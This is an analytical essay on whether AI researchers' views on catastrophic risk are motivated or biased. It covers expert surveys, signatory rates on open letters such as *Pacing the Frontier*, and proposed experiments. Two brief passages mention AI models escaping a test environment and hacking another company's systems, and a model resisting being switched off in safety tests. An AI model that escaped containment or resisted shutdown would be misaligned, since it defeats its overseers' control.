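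Insiders tend to expect faster progress. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of frontier companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happened at all, the median expert expected it in 2050.

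The panel's forecasts aren't a neutral standard, so the difference isn't necessarily salesmanship. One question was about the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. The figure was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase the panel expected over eight months had come in under three weeks.

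### A group selected by belief

A survey from February 2026 shows how strongly selection can affect a group's average. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in ESPAI.

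These people know the arguments for AI risk extremely well, and their estimates might be better than anyone else's. But someone who thought the risk was one in a million probably wouldn't spend a career on it or be invited to the meeting. One critic complained online that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, given them memos defending those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. That doesn't address how the guests were chosen, and the organisers themselves warn in their write-up that the sample probably leans towards people who already took the risks seriously.

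ESPAI's results illustrate how much selection alone can raise the median estimate. On its general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Counting only those respondents would raise the median from 5% to about 20%, most of the way to the safety leaders' 25%, even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind. A laboratory could produce high estimates in the same way if it hires people because they worry about AI, or if its founders started it because of that worry.

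### The UCL claim about uncertainty

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their survey that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it, which would support MacKenzie's account of builders. But the survey compared researchers with the British public, and researchers in universities, companies and government with one another. It did not identify the people closest to frontier models.

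Karanam describes the whole sample as "those closest to the technology", which would make the claim that AI researchers are less certain than the public. The available figures don't support this. On the UCL team's question about training data, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the public in an earlier British survey. This is only weak evidence that researchers are more certain, because people may answer "don't know" when they have never considered a question.

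The conclusion also wrongly equates disagreement with uncertainty. The UCL results show that researchers worry about different things, but each researcher might still be quite sure of their own answer.

Murphy and colleagues separated each person's own uncertainty from differences between people by asking LEAP's experts for a range as well as a best guess. The first accounted for about 49% of the variation in forecasts and the second for 51%. Comparing the first share for frontier builders, other AI researchers and outsiders would test the UCL claim. O'Donovan and colleagues could start with a cruder comparison, between people whose jobs "mostly" involve AI and the 20% who answered "somewhat".

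### "Dangerous, but better built by us"

Warnings from inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind refute the simplest version of the defensiveness hypothesis, that nobody with so much at stake can admit the danger. But the people giving these warnings may still be biased. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% might have said 30% if they had nothing to lose, and 10% sounds high only because so many people give lower estimates.

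In a subtler version of the hypothesis, frontier staff accept the danger but protect themselves with a different belief. Coxon described a possible example in TechSpot. He said that many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Believing this lets people keep their jobs, their shares and a good opinion of themselves. It also fits the dissonance research, since researchers who see themselves as the responsible ones in a dangerous race have less need to deny the danger. Coxon seems to suspect something similar, since The Washington Times (2026) reports that he urged laboratory researchers to examine what their environment was doing to them.

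The belief may also be correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out of the race. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of leading, and its lead would cut the risk to 15%. Joining then lowers the overall risk to 18.5%, before counting the risk added by making the race faster. If that adds one percentage point, the total is 19.5% and the company was right to join. If it adds two, the total is 20.5% and joining raised the risk. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so an honest person could reach either answer, and someone who prefers one answer could reach it without noticing their bias.

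Stanciuc doesn't think the insiders are hypocrites. In this account, they all believe the risk is real, but none can stop alone without handing the lead to whoever worries least, so their behavior doesn't require self-deception. The July open letter fits this explanation well, because its signatories asked the government to help develop ways to slow the whole frontier, and people who only wanted an excuse to continue would have had little reason to do that.

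However, the belief is suspiciously convenient when staff at several companies hold it. If the staff of three competing laboratories each think theirs is the most responsible, at least two of the groups are wrong. So far the evidence that they think so is mostly Coxon's description of one company, and people who already believed in Anthropic's approach are the most likely to have applied there.

This version changes the hypothesis from a claim that researchers underrate the risk from AI to a claim that they overrate the good their own employer does. Coxon and Hubinger agree that AI could kill everyone, yet one left Anthropic and the other stayed. Their estimates of the probability of extinction would not show whether motivated reasoning influenced either choice.

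## Reading the signatures on public statements

People sign open letters, or decline to, for many reasons besides what they believe about catastrophe. This limits what the signatures can show, even though some letters look like better evidence than the posts of nine outspoken employees because they carry more than a thousand names and list each person's employer.

### The main statements

Researchers have had at least five prominent chances since 2023 to put their names to a warning about advanced AI.

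| Statement | Date | What signatories supported | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Stopping the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 50,000 people within two months |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | AI scientists and other notable figures |
| "Right to warn" letter | June 2024 | Letting company staff criticise safety without retaliation | 13 current and former laboratory staff |
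| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Researchers and public figures |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | US help in building tools that could slow frontier AI | 1,134 AI company staff on the first day |

The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) describes how the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry in the weeks before publication. After that, anyone could sign. The Decoder named Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and three DeepMind researchers among the early signatories. Musk aside, leaders of AI companies mostly stayed away, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

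Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* reports that AI scientists and "notable figures" could put their names forward. The organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They classed 29 of the first 50 signatories as AI scientists. The other 21 include a congressman and two climate specialists, but also the chief executive and chief technology officer of OpenAI, so the "AI scientist" label is a poor guide to who builds AI.

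The company leaders' choices suggest that what they would have to give up mattered to them at least as much as how alarming a statement was. A pause would have set their companies back six months, while the extinction statement required nothing of them. Their choices fit a person who admits the danger but resists giving anything up to reduce it, but they also fit someone who thinks extinction is possible and a six-month pause is useless. Many people who signed the pause letter turned out to have doubts about the pause too.

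The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had far fewer signatories. Time reported that 11 of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees and that six of the 13 were anonymous. The signatories listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

*Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities growing beyond our ability to understand or control them. It doesn't mention extinction, and Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The statement probably drew more signatures because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) says in *More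 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident alarmed people inside the laboratories.

People on the other side have published statements too. In July 2023, more than 1,300 people signed an open letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity, organised by BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. That October, LeCun and the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng signed a joint statement on AI safety and openness organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Its signatories argued that public access to AI models makes the technology safer.

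Only the BCS letter contradicts the warnings directly. The people who signed Mozilla's statement accepted that AI could cause "current and future harms" but disagreed with the warnings about the remedy. A researcher who thought extinction quite likely could still sign it if they were more afraid of a few companies controlling AI. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its models at the time, so the position also suited its business, but many signatories didn't work for a company like that.

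### Numerators without denominators

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatories by 2 August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The BCS letter had about the same number three years earlier. The two lists drew on different groups of people, and neither records how many declined to sign, so the similar totals do not show that the field is evenly split.

To learn how common support for a statement is, we need its signatory rate, which is the number of people who signed divided by the number who could have signed. The pause letter has no useful denominator because anyone in the world could sign it, whereas AI Impacts knew whom it had invited to take the ESPAI survey.

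*Pacing the Frontier* is a better case because only employees of frontier AI companies could sign. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July 2026, the day of publication, has 533 signatories from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. On those figures, Anthropic's staff look 1.6 times as supportive. But OpenAI is the larger company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces staff counts that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn the same day, with 5,567 people at Anthropic and 10,473 at OpenAI. The signatory rates are then

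533 / 5,567 ≈ 9.6% for Anthropic, and 330 / 10,473 ≈ 3.2% for OpenAI,

so the gap is threefold.

LinkedIn counts depend on people updating their profiles, and they can include contractors and former staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes a lower figure from Anthropic's registration filing, for the end of September, two months after the letter. If the company was still hiring over the summer, it had fewer people in July than the filing gives, and LinkedIn's count was more than 5% too high.

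A larger problem is that the defensiveness hypothesis is about machine learning researchers, but these counts cover all employees. Some signatories are recruiters, account executives and designers. Removing non-technical staff from the denominator could change the comparison a lot if the two companies employ different proportions of them. The last row of the table uses invented proportions to show how much.

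| Denominator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, from LinkedIn | 9.6% of 5,567 | 3.2% of 10,473 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic's own filing; OpenAI from LinkedIn | 10.1% of 5,300 | 3.2% of 10,473 | 3.2 |
| Technical staff only, if they are half of Anthropic and a quarter of OpenAI | 20.1% of 2,650 | 12.6% of 2,618 | 1.6 |

The last row also counts every signatory as technical, which is false but affects both companies. Anthropic's rate doubles and OpenAI's quadruples, so the ratio between them halves. The order of the two companies is much harder to change. Their rates across all staff would be equal only if OpenAI had about 3,300 employees, less than a third of LinkedIn's count.

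Trask calculated a signing rate of 1.9% for Google by dividing 199 signatories by 10,219 staff, but the two numbers cover different groups. Google employs well over 150,000 people, so 10,219 must be roughly the number at Google DeepMind, while the signatories include Google employees from outside it, such as a security officer in the cloud business. Dividing by the whole company's staff would give a rate of about 0.1%. The best denominator would be the number of people at Google who work on frontier AI, which outsiders don't know.

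Job titles don't reliably show which signatories are machine learning researchers. Many signatories gave no title, and at Anthropic and OpenAI "Member of Technical Staff" covers both people who train models and people who keep the servers running. So even the best available list isn't enough to calculate what share of machine learning researchers signed.

### What a signature mixes

Even a correct rate wouldn't measure belief. People sign a statement only if they were asked to or came across it in time, agree with enough of the wording, and are willing to sign publicly. That willingness depends on what their employer allows, what consequences they fear, and how much they want publicity for themselves or the cause.

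Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of staff at both companies agree with the statement. At Anthropic, 40% of these people hear about it in time, and 40% of those who hear about it sign. At OpenAI the figures are 20% and 27%. The signatory rates would be

60% × 40% × 40% = 9.6%, and 60% × 20% × 27% ≈ 3.2%,

the same as the real ones, although the two workforces hold identical opinions. In effect the list is a survey with a very low response rate and only one possible answer.

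Organisers also choose wording to attract signatures. Mowshowitz, a commentator who strongly supports *Pacing the Frontier*, thinks it says as much as it could without losing important signatories. The statement uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", asks for preparation instead of action, and doesn't specify the worst dangers. Mowshowitz believes the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" lets readers think of today's security failures while signatories think of AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but he approves of the ambiguity.

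The signatories' comments show that people with different views on slowing AI could sign the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that survival depends on slowing it down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought we might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but considered it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping". Each counts as one signature in the total. News outlets often omit these differences. For example, ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI, but the statement doesn't include that request.

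Whether someone was asked to sign matters most for famous people, because organisers try hardest to recruit those whose names will impress readers. A chief scientist may get a personal call about a statement that a new engineer never sees. Mowshowitz notes that about 4% of staff signed overall, while the rate among the biggest names was far higher, and suspects that this kind of recruiting took place. It could explain the gap even if senior researchers are no more concerned than junior ones, so the gap may not be evidence against the identity motive.

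An employer's attitude can change how many employees sign a statement, even if their views stay the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so an OpenAI employee who signed it was agreeing with management. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, the day after the statement came out, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 criticised management, and it followed a dispute over agreements that could have let OpenAI take back former employees' equity. Altman had called that possibility embarrassing and promised to change the terms, but TechRepublic reports that every current OpenAI employee on the letter still signed anonymously.

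At most 11 current or former OpenAI staff signed in 2024, and 330 current staff signed in 2026. Concern at the company may well have grown in two years of rapid progress, but we can't tell how much from these numbers, because signing had also become much safer. Still, not everyone thought it was free of risk. Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267 were anonymous. Some may have feared their employer, and others may have wanted to avoid strangers online.

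Publicity also influenced the list in small ways. An OpenAI employee with a large following as "roon" signed with a real name, but says the organisers thought the pseudonym would be "cooler".

### Why experts signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories of the pause letter whether they believed what they had signed. In the spring of 2023 they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails, and 37 people took part. They spoke with 21 of them, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives, and the rest filled in a form.

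Almost none of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec studied had signed hoping for a six-month pause, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Struckman and Kupiec also report, without giving a number, that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe.

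The signatories did share a belief that AI development was moving too fast, and they wanted someone to notice. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful without looking weak next to competitors. Others wanted regulators to act or the public to pay attention. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought the letter was the only way to get that much media coverage.

Their worries resemble those in the UCL survey. They talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and people growing attached to chatbots. A few put existential risk first, including James Koppel, a software researcher who thought even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

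Counting the early signatories as people worried about extinction would therefore have overestimated that worry, perhaps by several times, though the study is too small to determine by how much. About three in four of the people contacted didn't contribute, and those who disagreed with the letter may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Most of the conversations took place in late April and May, after critics had attacked the letter, so some signatories may have backed away from a text they had liked better in March.

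The result doesn't transfer directly to the extinction statement, which is a single sentence about extinction risk, so nobody could sign it while disagreeing with most of the text. But the statement doesn't specify how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both think it deserves to be a global priority.

The interviews also offer evidence about defensiveness. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems through rewards), said that AI researchers were not sensitive enough to standard engineering practice, and that no civil engineer would test a new kind of bridge by letting the public try it. He recalled being excited in his early work when a system did something unexpected, but said this seemed less "cool" once the public could use such systems. Barto's long career in the field gave him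 reasons to defend it, but he criticised it anyway. However, Struckman and Kupiec found nearly all their interviewees on a list of people who had signed a warning, so they were unlikely to meet many researchers who wouldn't sign one.

### People who didn't sign

A missing signature is even weaker evidence of dismissal than a signature is of concern. Hinton didn't sign the pause letter, so anyone judging by signatures in April 2023 would have wrongly counted him as dismissive. He told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left Google, and he signed the extinction statement within weeks of leaving.

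Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, signed the pause letter and urged the US Senate to regulate AI. Yet The Decoder reported that his name was missing from the extinction statement when it came out. He evidently wanted action on AI, so his absence from one list is weak evidence that he dismissed AI's dangers in general.

Some worried researchers aren't eligible to sign. Bengio and Russell couldn't sign *Pacing the Frontier* because they don't work for a frontier company. Others may find the wording too weak. An employee who agreed with Soares that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger could refuse to sign for that reason, and would be missing from the list just like a colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary.

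The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of a company's staff are concerned about catastrophic risk. The table shows two statements, each signed by 9.4% of the staff, which is close to the real rate at Anthropic. Hardly any unconcerned staff sign the first statement, but many sign the second because it is vague.

| | Blunt statement | Vague statement |
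|---|---|---|
| Concerned staff who sign | 15% | 11% |
| Other staff who sign | 1% | 7% |
| Chance that a signatory is concerned | 96% | 70% |
| Chance that a non-signatory is concerned | 56% | 59% |

If someone signed the blunt statement, the chance that they are concerned rises from 60% to 96%. If they didn't sign, it falls only to 56%, because most concerned people didn't sign either. A signature on the vague statement is weak evidence of concern, and the lack of one means almost nothing.

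A refusal is more informative when we know that the person had seen the text and was free to sign it. LeCun is the usual example. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that he had not signed the extinction statement, and he has explained his views often enough to leave no doubt that he disagreed with it. The missing signature adds nothing to those explanations, and it doesn't show why he holds his views.

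LeCun endorsed the Asilomar Principles, which AI researchers and company leaders agreed on in 2017. One principle calls for efforts against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept that principle without changing their mind.

### Statements by companies and governments

Some statements are signed only by organizations. In November 2026, according to The Next Web, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing of AI systems and shared warnings about serious incidents. At each company, a few executives, lawyers and public relations staff decided to sign, and the engineers may not have known until the news was public.

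Company signatures don't reliably reflect what researchers believe. Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call, but *Pacing the Frontier* had 191 signatories from Google and 62 from Meta on its first day. Those people may have changed their minds by November, but more likely nobody asked them about the Paris Call.

Companies also sign for commercial reasons. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* came out, 235 companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that Microsoft coordinated it, that Nvidia and Amazon signed, and that OpenAI joined later. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign and published its own position instead. The letter may be right about open models, but it gives the companies' views on a policy that affects their sales, not their researchers'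 views on catastrophe.

A company can also describe the danger differently to different audiences. In July 2026 Anthropic announced its support for *Pacing the Frontier*. In October it filed the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as mentioning existential risk only briefly, playing down the danger, and making clear that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The 533 employees who had signed in July presumably didn't soften their views to suit investors. Government signatures are even weaker evidence of what researchers believe, since a minister's signature reflects diplomacy and industrial policy, and few ministers have trained a model.

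### What the lists can show

The strongest form of the defensiveness hypothesis is that nobody with so much at stake can admit the danger. Bengio and a few laboratory staff are enough to refute it, whatever share of the field they represent, and the extinction statement adds many more names. At least four of its signers had every motive that the hypothesis describes. According to the Center for AI Safety, Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world when they signed. Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT, signed as chief scientist of OpenAI. David Silver, a leading scientist behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, signed while working at Google DeepMind.

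Such warnings may be advertising when they come from a chief executive, but that explanation is much less convincing for Barto, a retired professor who also signed, or for Hinton, who had just left Google. It also doesn't explain *Pacing the Frontier* very well, since most of its 867 signatories are not public figures with a product to promote.

If the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* meant what they signed, the lists also show that at least one in ten Anthropic employees thinks there is a real risk of AI progress outrunning human control. The true share could be anything from 10% to nearly 100%. At OpenAI the minimum is about 3%. So some employees at both companies will admit the danger, but most may still avoid thinking about it.

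A few people signed more than one statement, so we can follow them as their interests change. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan both signed the extinction statement in 2023 as Berkeley professors. By July 2026 Song was a vice president for AI research at Meta and Dragan led AI safety at Google, and both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Taking a senior job at an AI company evidently didn't stop either of them from warning about AI in public, but it may have changed what they believe, because the later statement doesn't mention extinction.

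## Designing a study that could detect motivated dismissal

Song and Dragan both changed jobs, but nobody recorded their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe before and after the move. Even a recorded fall would not have been enough to show motivated dismissal, because they might have learned something reassuring at work or already been growing less worried when they accepted the job.

To detect a motive, a study has to change what people stand to lose without changing what they know. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) reviews research on American opinion and finds that little of it does this. In one experiment, a message that scientists agree about climate change did not sway well-informed Republicans. They may have wanted the message to be false, or they may have wanted the truth but distrusted the scientists. Either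 would produce the same result, which Druckman and McGrath call the "observational equivalence problem". Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a test can succeed only if experimenters manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

### Following people through a change of job

The most direct approach is to ask the same researchers for a probability of catastrophe every year and record their employer, their shares and what they have read. Some will move from a university to an AI company or receive equity. If money makes people dismiss the risk, their estimates should fall relative to those of similar researchers who did neither. For example, the first group's estimates might go from 12% to 9% while the second group's go from 10% to 13%. If the first group had followed the second group's trend, its estimates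 would have risen to 15%, so they are 6 points lower than expected.

This comparison removes lasting differences between people, such as temperament and training, but not all selection. Someone whose worry is fading may accept an offer they would have refused a year earlier. Surveying people several times before the move would show whether their worry was already declining. A better comparison group would be people who wanted the same job but didn't get it for an unrelated reason, such as a hiring freeze.

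New jobs also bring new knowledge, because staff at a leading laboratory see unreleased models. A study could help separate the effects of money and knowledge by comparing employees who hold different amounts of equity. When a company's value jumps, employees with many shares gain more than colleagues with few, although both have seen the same models and heard the same news. If only the large shareholders become less worried, knowledge is a poor explanation. But large shareholders often joined early and may be more committed to the company for other reasons.

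The main practical difficulty is keeping people in the study. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 to the earlier answers. Those 49 people's combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant. If one researcher in ten moved from a university to a company over such a period, 49 people would include about five movers. At the same retention rate, a study would need about 14,000 people in the first round to end up with 200 movers, twice as many as answered ESPAI in 2023 and the UCL survey combined.

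The LEAP panel is a more promising base. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both its first survey, in summer 2025, and its eighth, in spring 2026. The panel also gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, so the institute has a baseline for anyone who changes jobs later. It plans to run the panel for three years, but so few members work at the leading companies that it will probably see only a handful of relevant job changes.

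### Raising or lowering the threat

A survey can also change the threat to researchers' self-image directly. In a self-affirmation experiment, half of the participants, chosen at random, spend a few minutes writing about a value important to them and unrelated to the topic, such as family or religion. The others write about a value that matters little to them. Everyone then reads the same argument for AI risk and gives a probability. In the dissonance research, people stopped adjusting their attitudes once they had another way to feel good about themselves. If researchers dismiss AI risk to protect their self-image, the first group should give higher estimates.

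Higher risk estimates after affirmation wouldn't be enough to show that researchers had been defensive, because writing about a cherished value may just make people more agreeable. Some participants should therefore read an argument that the risk is small, which affirmation would make more persuasive if it made people agreeable, but not if it only made them less defensive. The experiment should also include people with no stake in AI, such as physicists, as a comparison group like the men in Kunda's caffeine experiment. If affirmation changed nobody's estimate, the result would be hard to interpret. Researchers might not be defensive, or a few minutes of writing might be too little to make them less so, and it wouldn't ease anyone's worry about the value of their shares.

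Another option is to keep the evidence the same and vary how unwelcome its implications are. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which supporters of free markets found evidence of climate change more credible when they read about geoengineering as a market-based solution. With AI, half of the researchers could read that the remedy is a ban on large training runs, and the other half that it is technical research they could do themselves. Under the defensiveness hypothesis, the second group should be more concerned. However, researchers told that research can solve the problem may reasonably think catastrophe less likely, which would hide the effect. The survey should therefore include a question about how likely catastrophe would be if nobody acted.

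Varying the order of information provides a stricter test. A person who wants only the truth should reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports two experiments on American ballot propositions that used this principle. In one, participants learned whether their own party's politicians supported a proposition, either before or after reading reasons for and against it, and the order made no difference.

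In the other experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for it were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% when they knew their side from the start.

In a survey, some AI researchers could learn that a proposed law would restrict their own subfield before reading the evidence behind the law, and others could learn this afterward. If those who learned it first rated the danger lower, neither knowledge nor job selection would easily explain the difference. Memory might explain it, since people best remember the first and last things they read. Little and Nunnari always put the motivating information first or last to reduce this problem.

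Their results also suggest that ordinary surveys may sample the wrong people. If arguing produces more bias than belonging to a group does, researchers who debate AI risk in public may be more biased than colleagues who only fill in questionnaires. This would apply equally to people who warn about the risk.

### When doubting one side more is reasonable

In another common design, people judge equally strong arguments on both sides, as in the capital punishment experiment that Kunda reviewed. For AI, experimenters could describe one safety test and change only its result, so that a model resists being switched off in one version and complies in the other. Machine learning researchers would then rate the test's quality. If they are defensive, they should find more fault with the version in which the model resists.

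But a person with no motive at all might do the same. Suppose a researcher has good reasons to think that a certain danger is only 5% likely to be real. A new study has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case its conclusion is right, and otherwise its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. If the study reports that the danger is real, the chance that it is sound becomes

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 9%.

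If the study reports no danger, the chance that it is sound rises to about 66%. The researcher should therefore trust the reassuring study seven times as much as the alarming one, even if they don't want either result. The alarming study still raises their estimate of the danger from 5% to about 14%. A colleague whose initial estimate was 50% would trust both studies equally.

Coulson found a similar pattern in an experiment on social and political topics. People rated arguments according to what they already believed, but their opinions then changed in line with Bayesian principles and didn't move further apart. The ratings alone would have looked like motivated reasoning.

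Scholars disagree about whether to call such uneven scrutiny a bias. An essay from the Cultural Cognition Project argues that people who weigh new evidence partly by their existing beliefs will still approach the truth, but more slowly than if they used independent standards. It reserves "motivated reasoning" for cases where a goal other than accuracy determines the weight. In Druckman and McGrath's stricter account, someone who wants the truth may distrust a study because of its source, but not because its conclusion contradicts the belief in question. Hahn and Harris (2014) stress that researchers should compare people with an optimal model of reasoning before calling them biased.

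The strict view has a practical advantage, because a researcher who trusts a study less whenever its findings are alarming could take a very long time to notice a real danger. But the researcher in the example above follows Bayes' rule, so it is hard to call them irrational. This dispute matters less for testing the defensiveness hypothesis. Even if uneven scrutiny is a bias, people with nothing to lose have it too, so it isn't evidence of a motive.

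Little and Nunnari describe an experiment by Thaler that avoids the problem. Participants gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether the message was true. Since they considered both answers equally likely, a person without a motive should have trusted either message equally. Participants tended to trust the message that moved them towards what they wanted to believe.

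For AI researchers, the question would need a known answer, such as how often a particular model resisted shutdown in 100 tests. Defensive researchers should be more inclined to disbelieve a message saying the true number is higher than their estimate. The results could mislead if people gave careless round numbers instead of estimates they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low, and a bias about shutdown tests might not extend to beliefs about extinction risk.

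*Bayesian or biased?*, a study by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, compared people's updated political beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian. More analytic thinkers came closer to the Bayesian's beliefs. This is some evidence against the idea that cleverness makes AI researchers especially good at deceiving themselves, although the participants weren't judging the safety of their own work.

### Finding views that people hide

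Researchers might also misreport what they believe. A list experiment lets them report an awkward opinion without revealing which of them hold it. Half of the participants see four ordinary statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this month", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I think my field's work could cause human extinction". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% agree with the added statement. If only 30% agree when asked directly, about one researcher in ten is hiding their concern.

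Such a gap would not be evidence of motivated dismissal, because motivated reasoners believe what they say. The experiment is useful for ruling out concealment, which can look like dismissal from outside. It would be most valuable at frontier companies, where, according to Coxon, staff voice some fears only in private.

List experiments can fail to protect people for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true. They also need many participants, since the four ordinary statements add noise. If the counts had a standard deviation of 1, a survey would need about 3,100 people to reliably detect a 10-point gap between hidden and stated concern, ignoring error in the direct answers, which would raise the number. Detecting a gap of the same size between two groups' hidden concern would take about 12,500 people.

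### Trying to change researchers' minds

Field's reading experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing AI researchers in this way, but it varied the arguments they read, not their motive to dismiss them. The randomly assigned passages came from Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, with a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI for comparison. Answers to the nine statements moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance.

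Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. If individual changes on a statement had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.55 points or more between people who read a warning and people who read the WIRED article. An average shift of that size would have required more than half of the people who read a warning to move a full step, for example from "neutral" to "agree".

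Even a much larger experiment with the same result would not show defensiveness, because each respondent had the same stake in AI whichever passage they read, and comparing the passages can't measure that stake's effect. One respondent objected that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and that the same logic applied to computer chips would predict transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics, but a chemist with no stake in AI could raise the same objection. Field also didn't include a passage arguing that the risk is small, which would have shown whether respondents resisted warnings in particular or just seldom change their minds.

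Familiarity with the arguments can look like defensiveness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard survey that matched 89 people's answers from before and after an hour of talk and discussion about AI and extinction. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 10 who called their knowledge expert-level, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. But people who knew more had not started out less worried, so familiarity probably explains why none of the experts raised their estimates.

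Longer conversations may have more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked them about the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Interviewees were split on both. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 30 who had at some point said AGI would never arrive, nine later estimated when it might.

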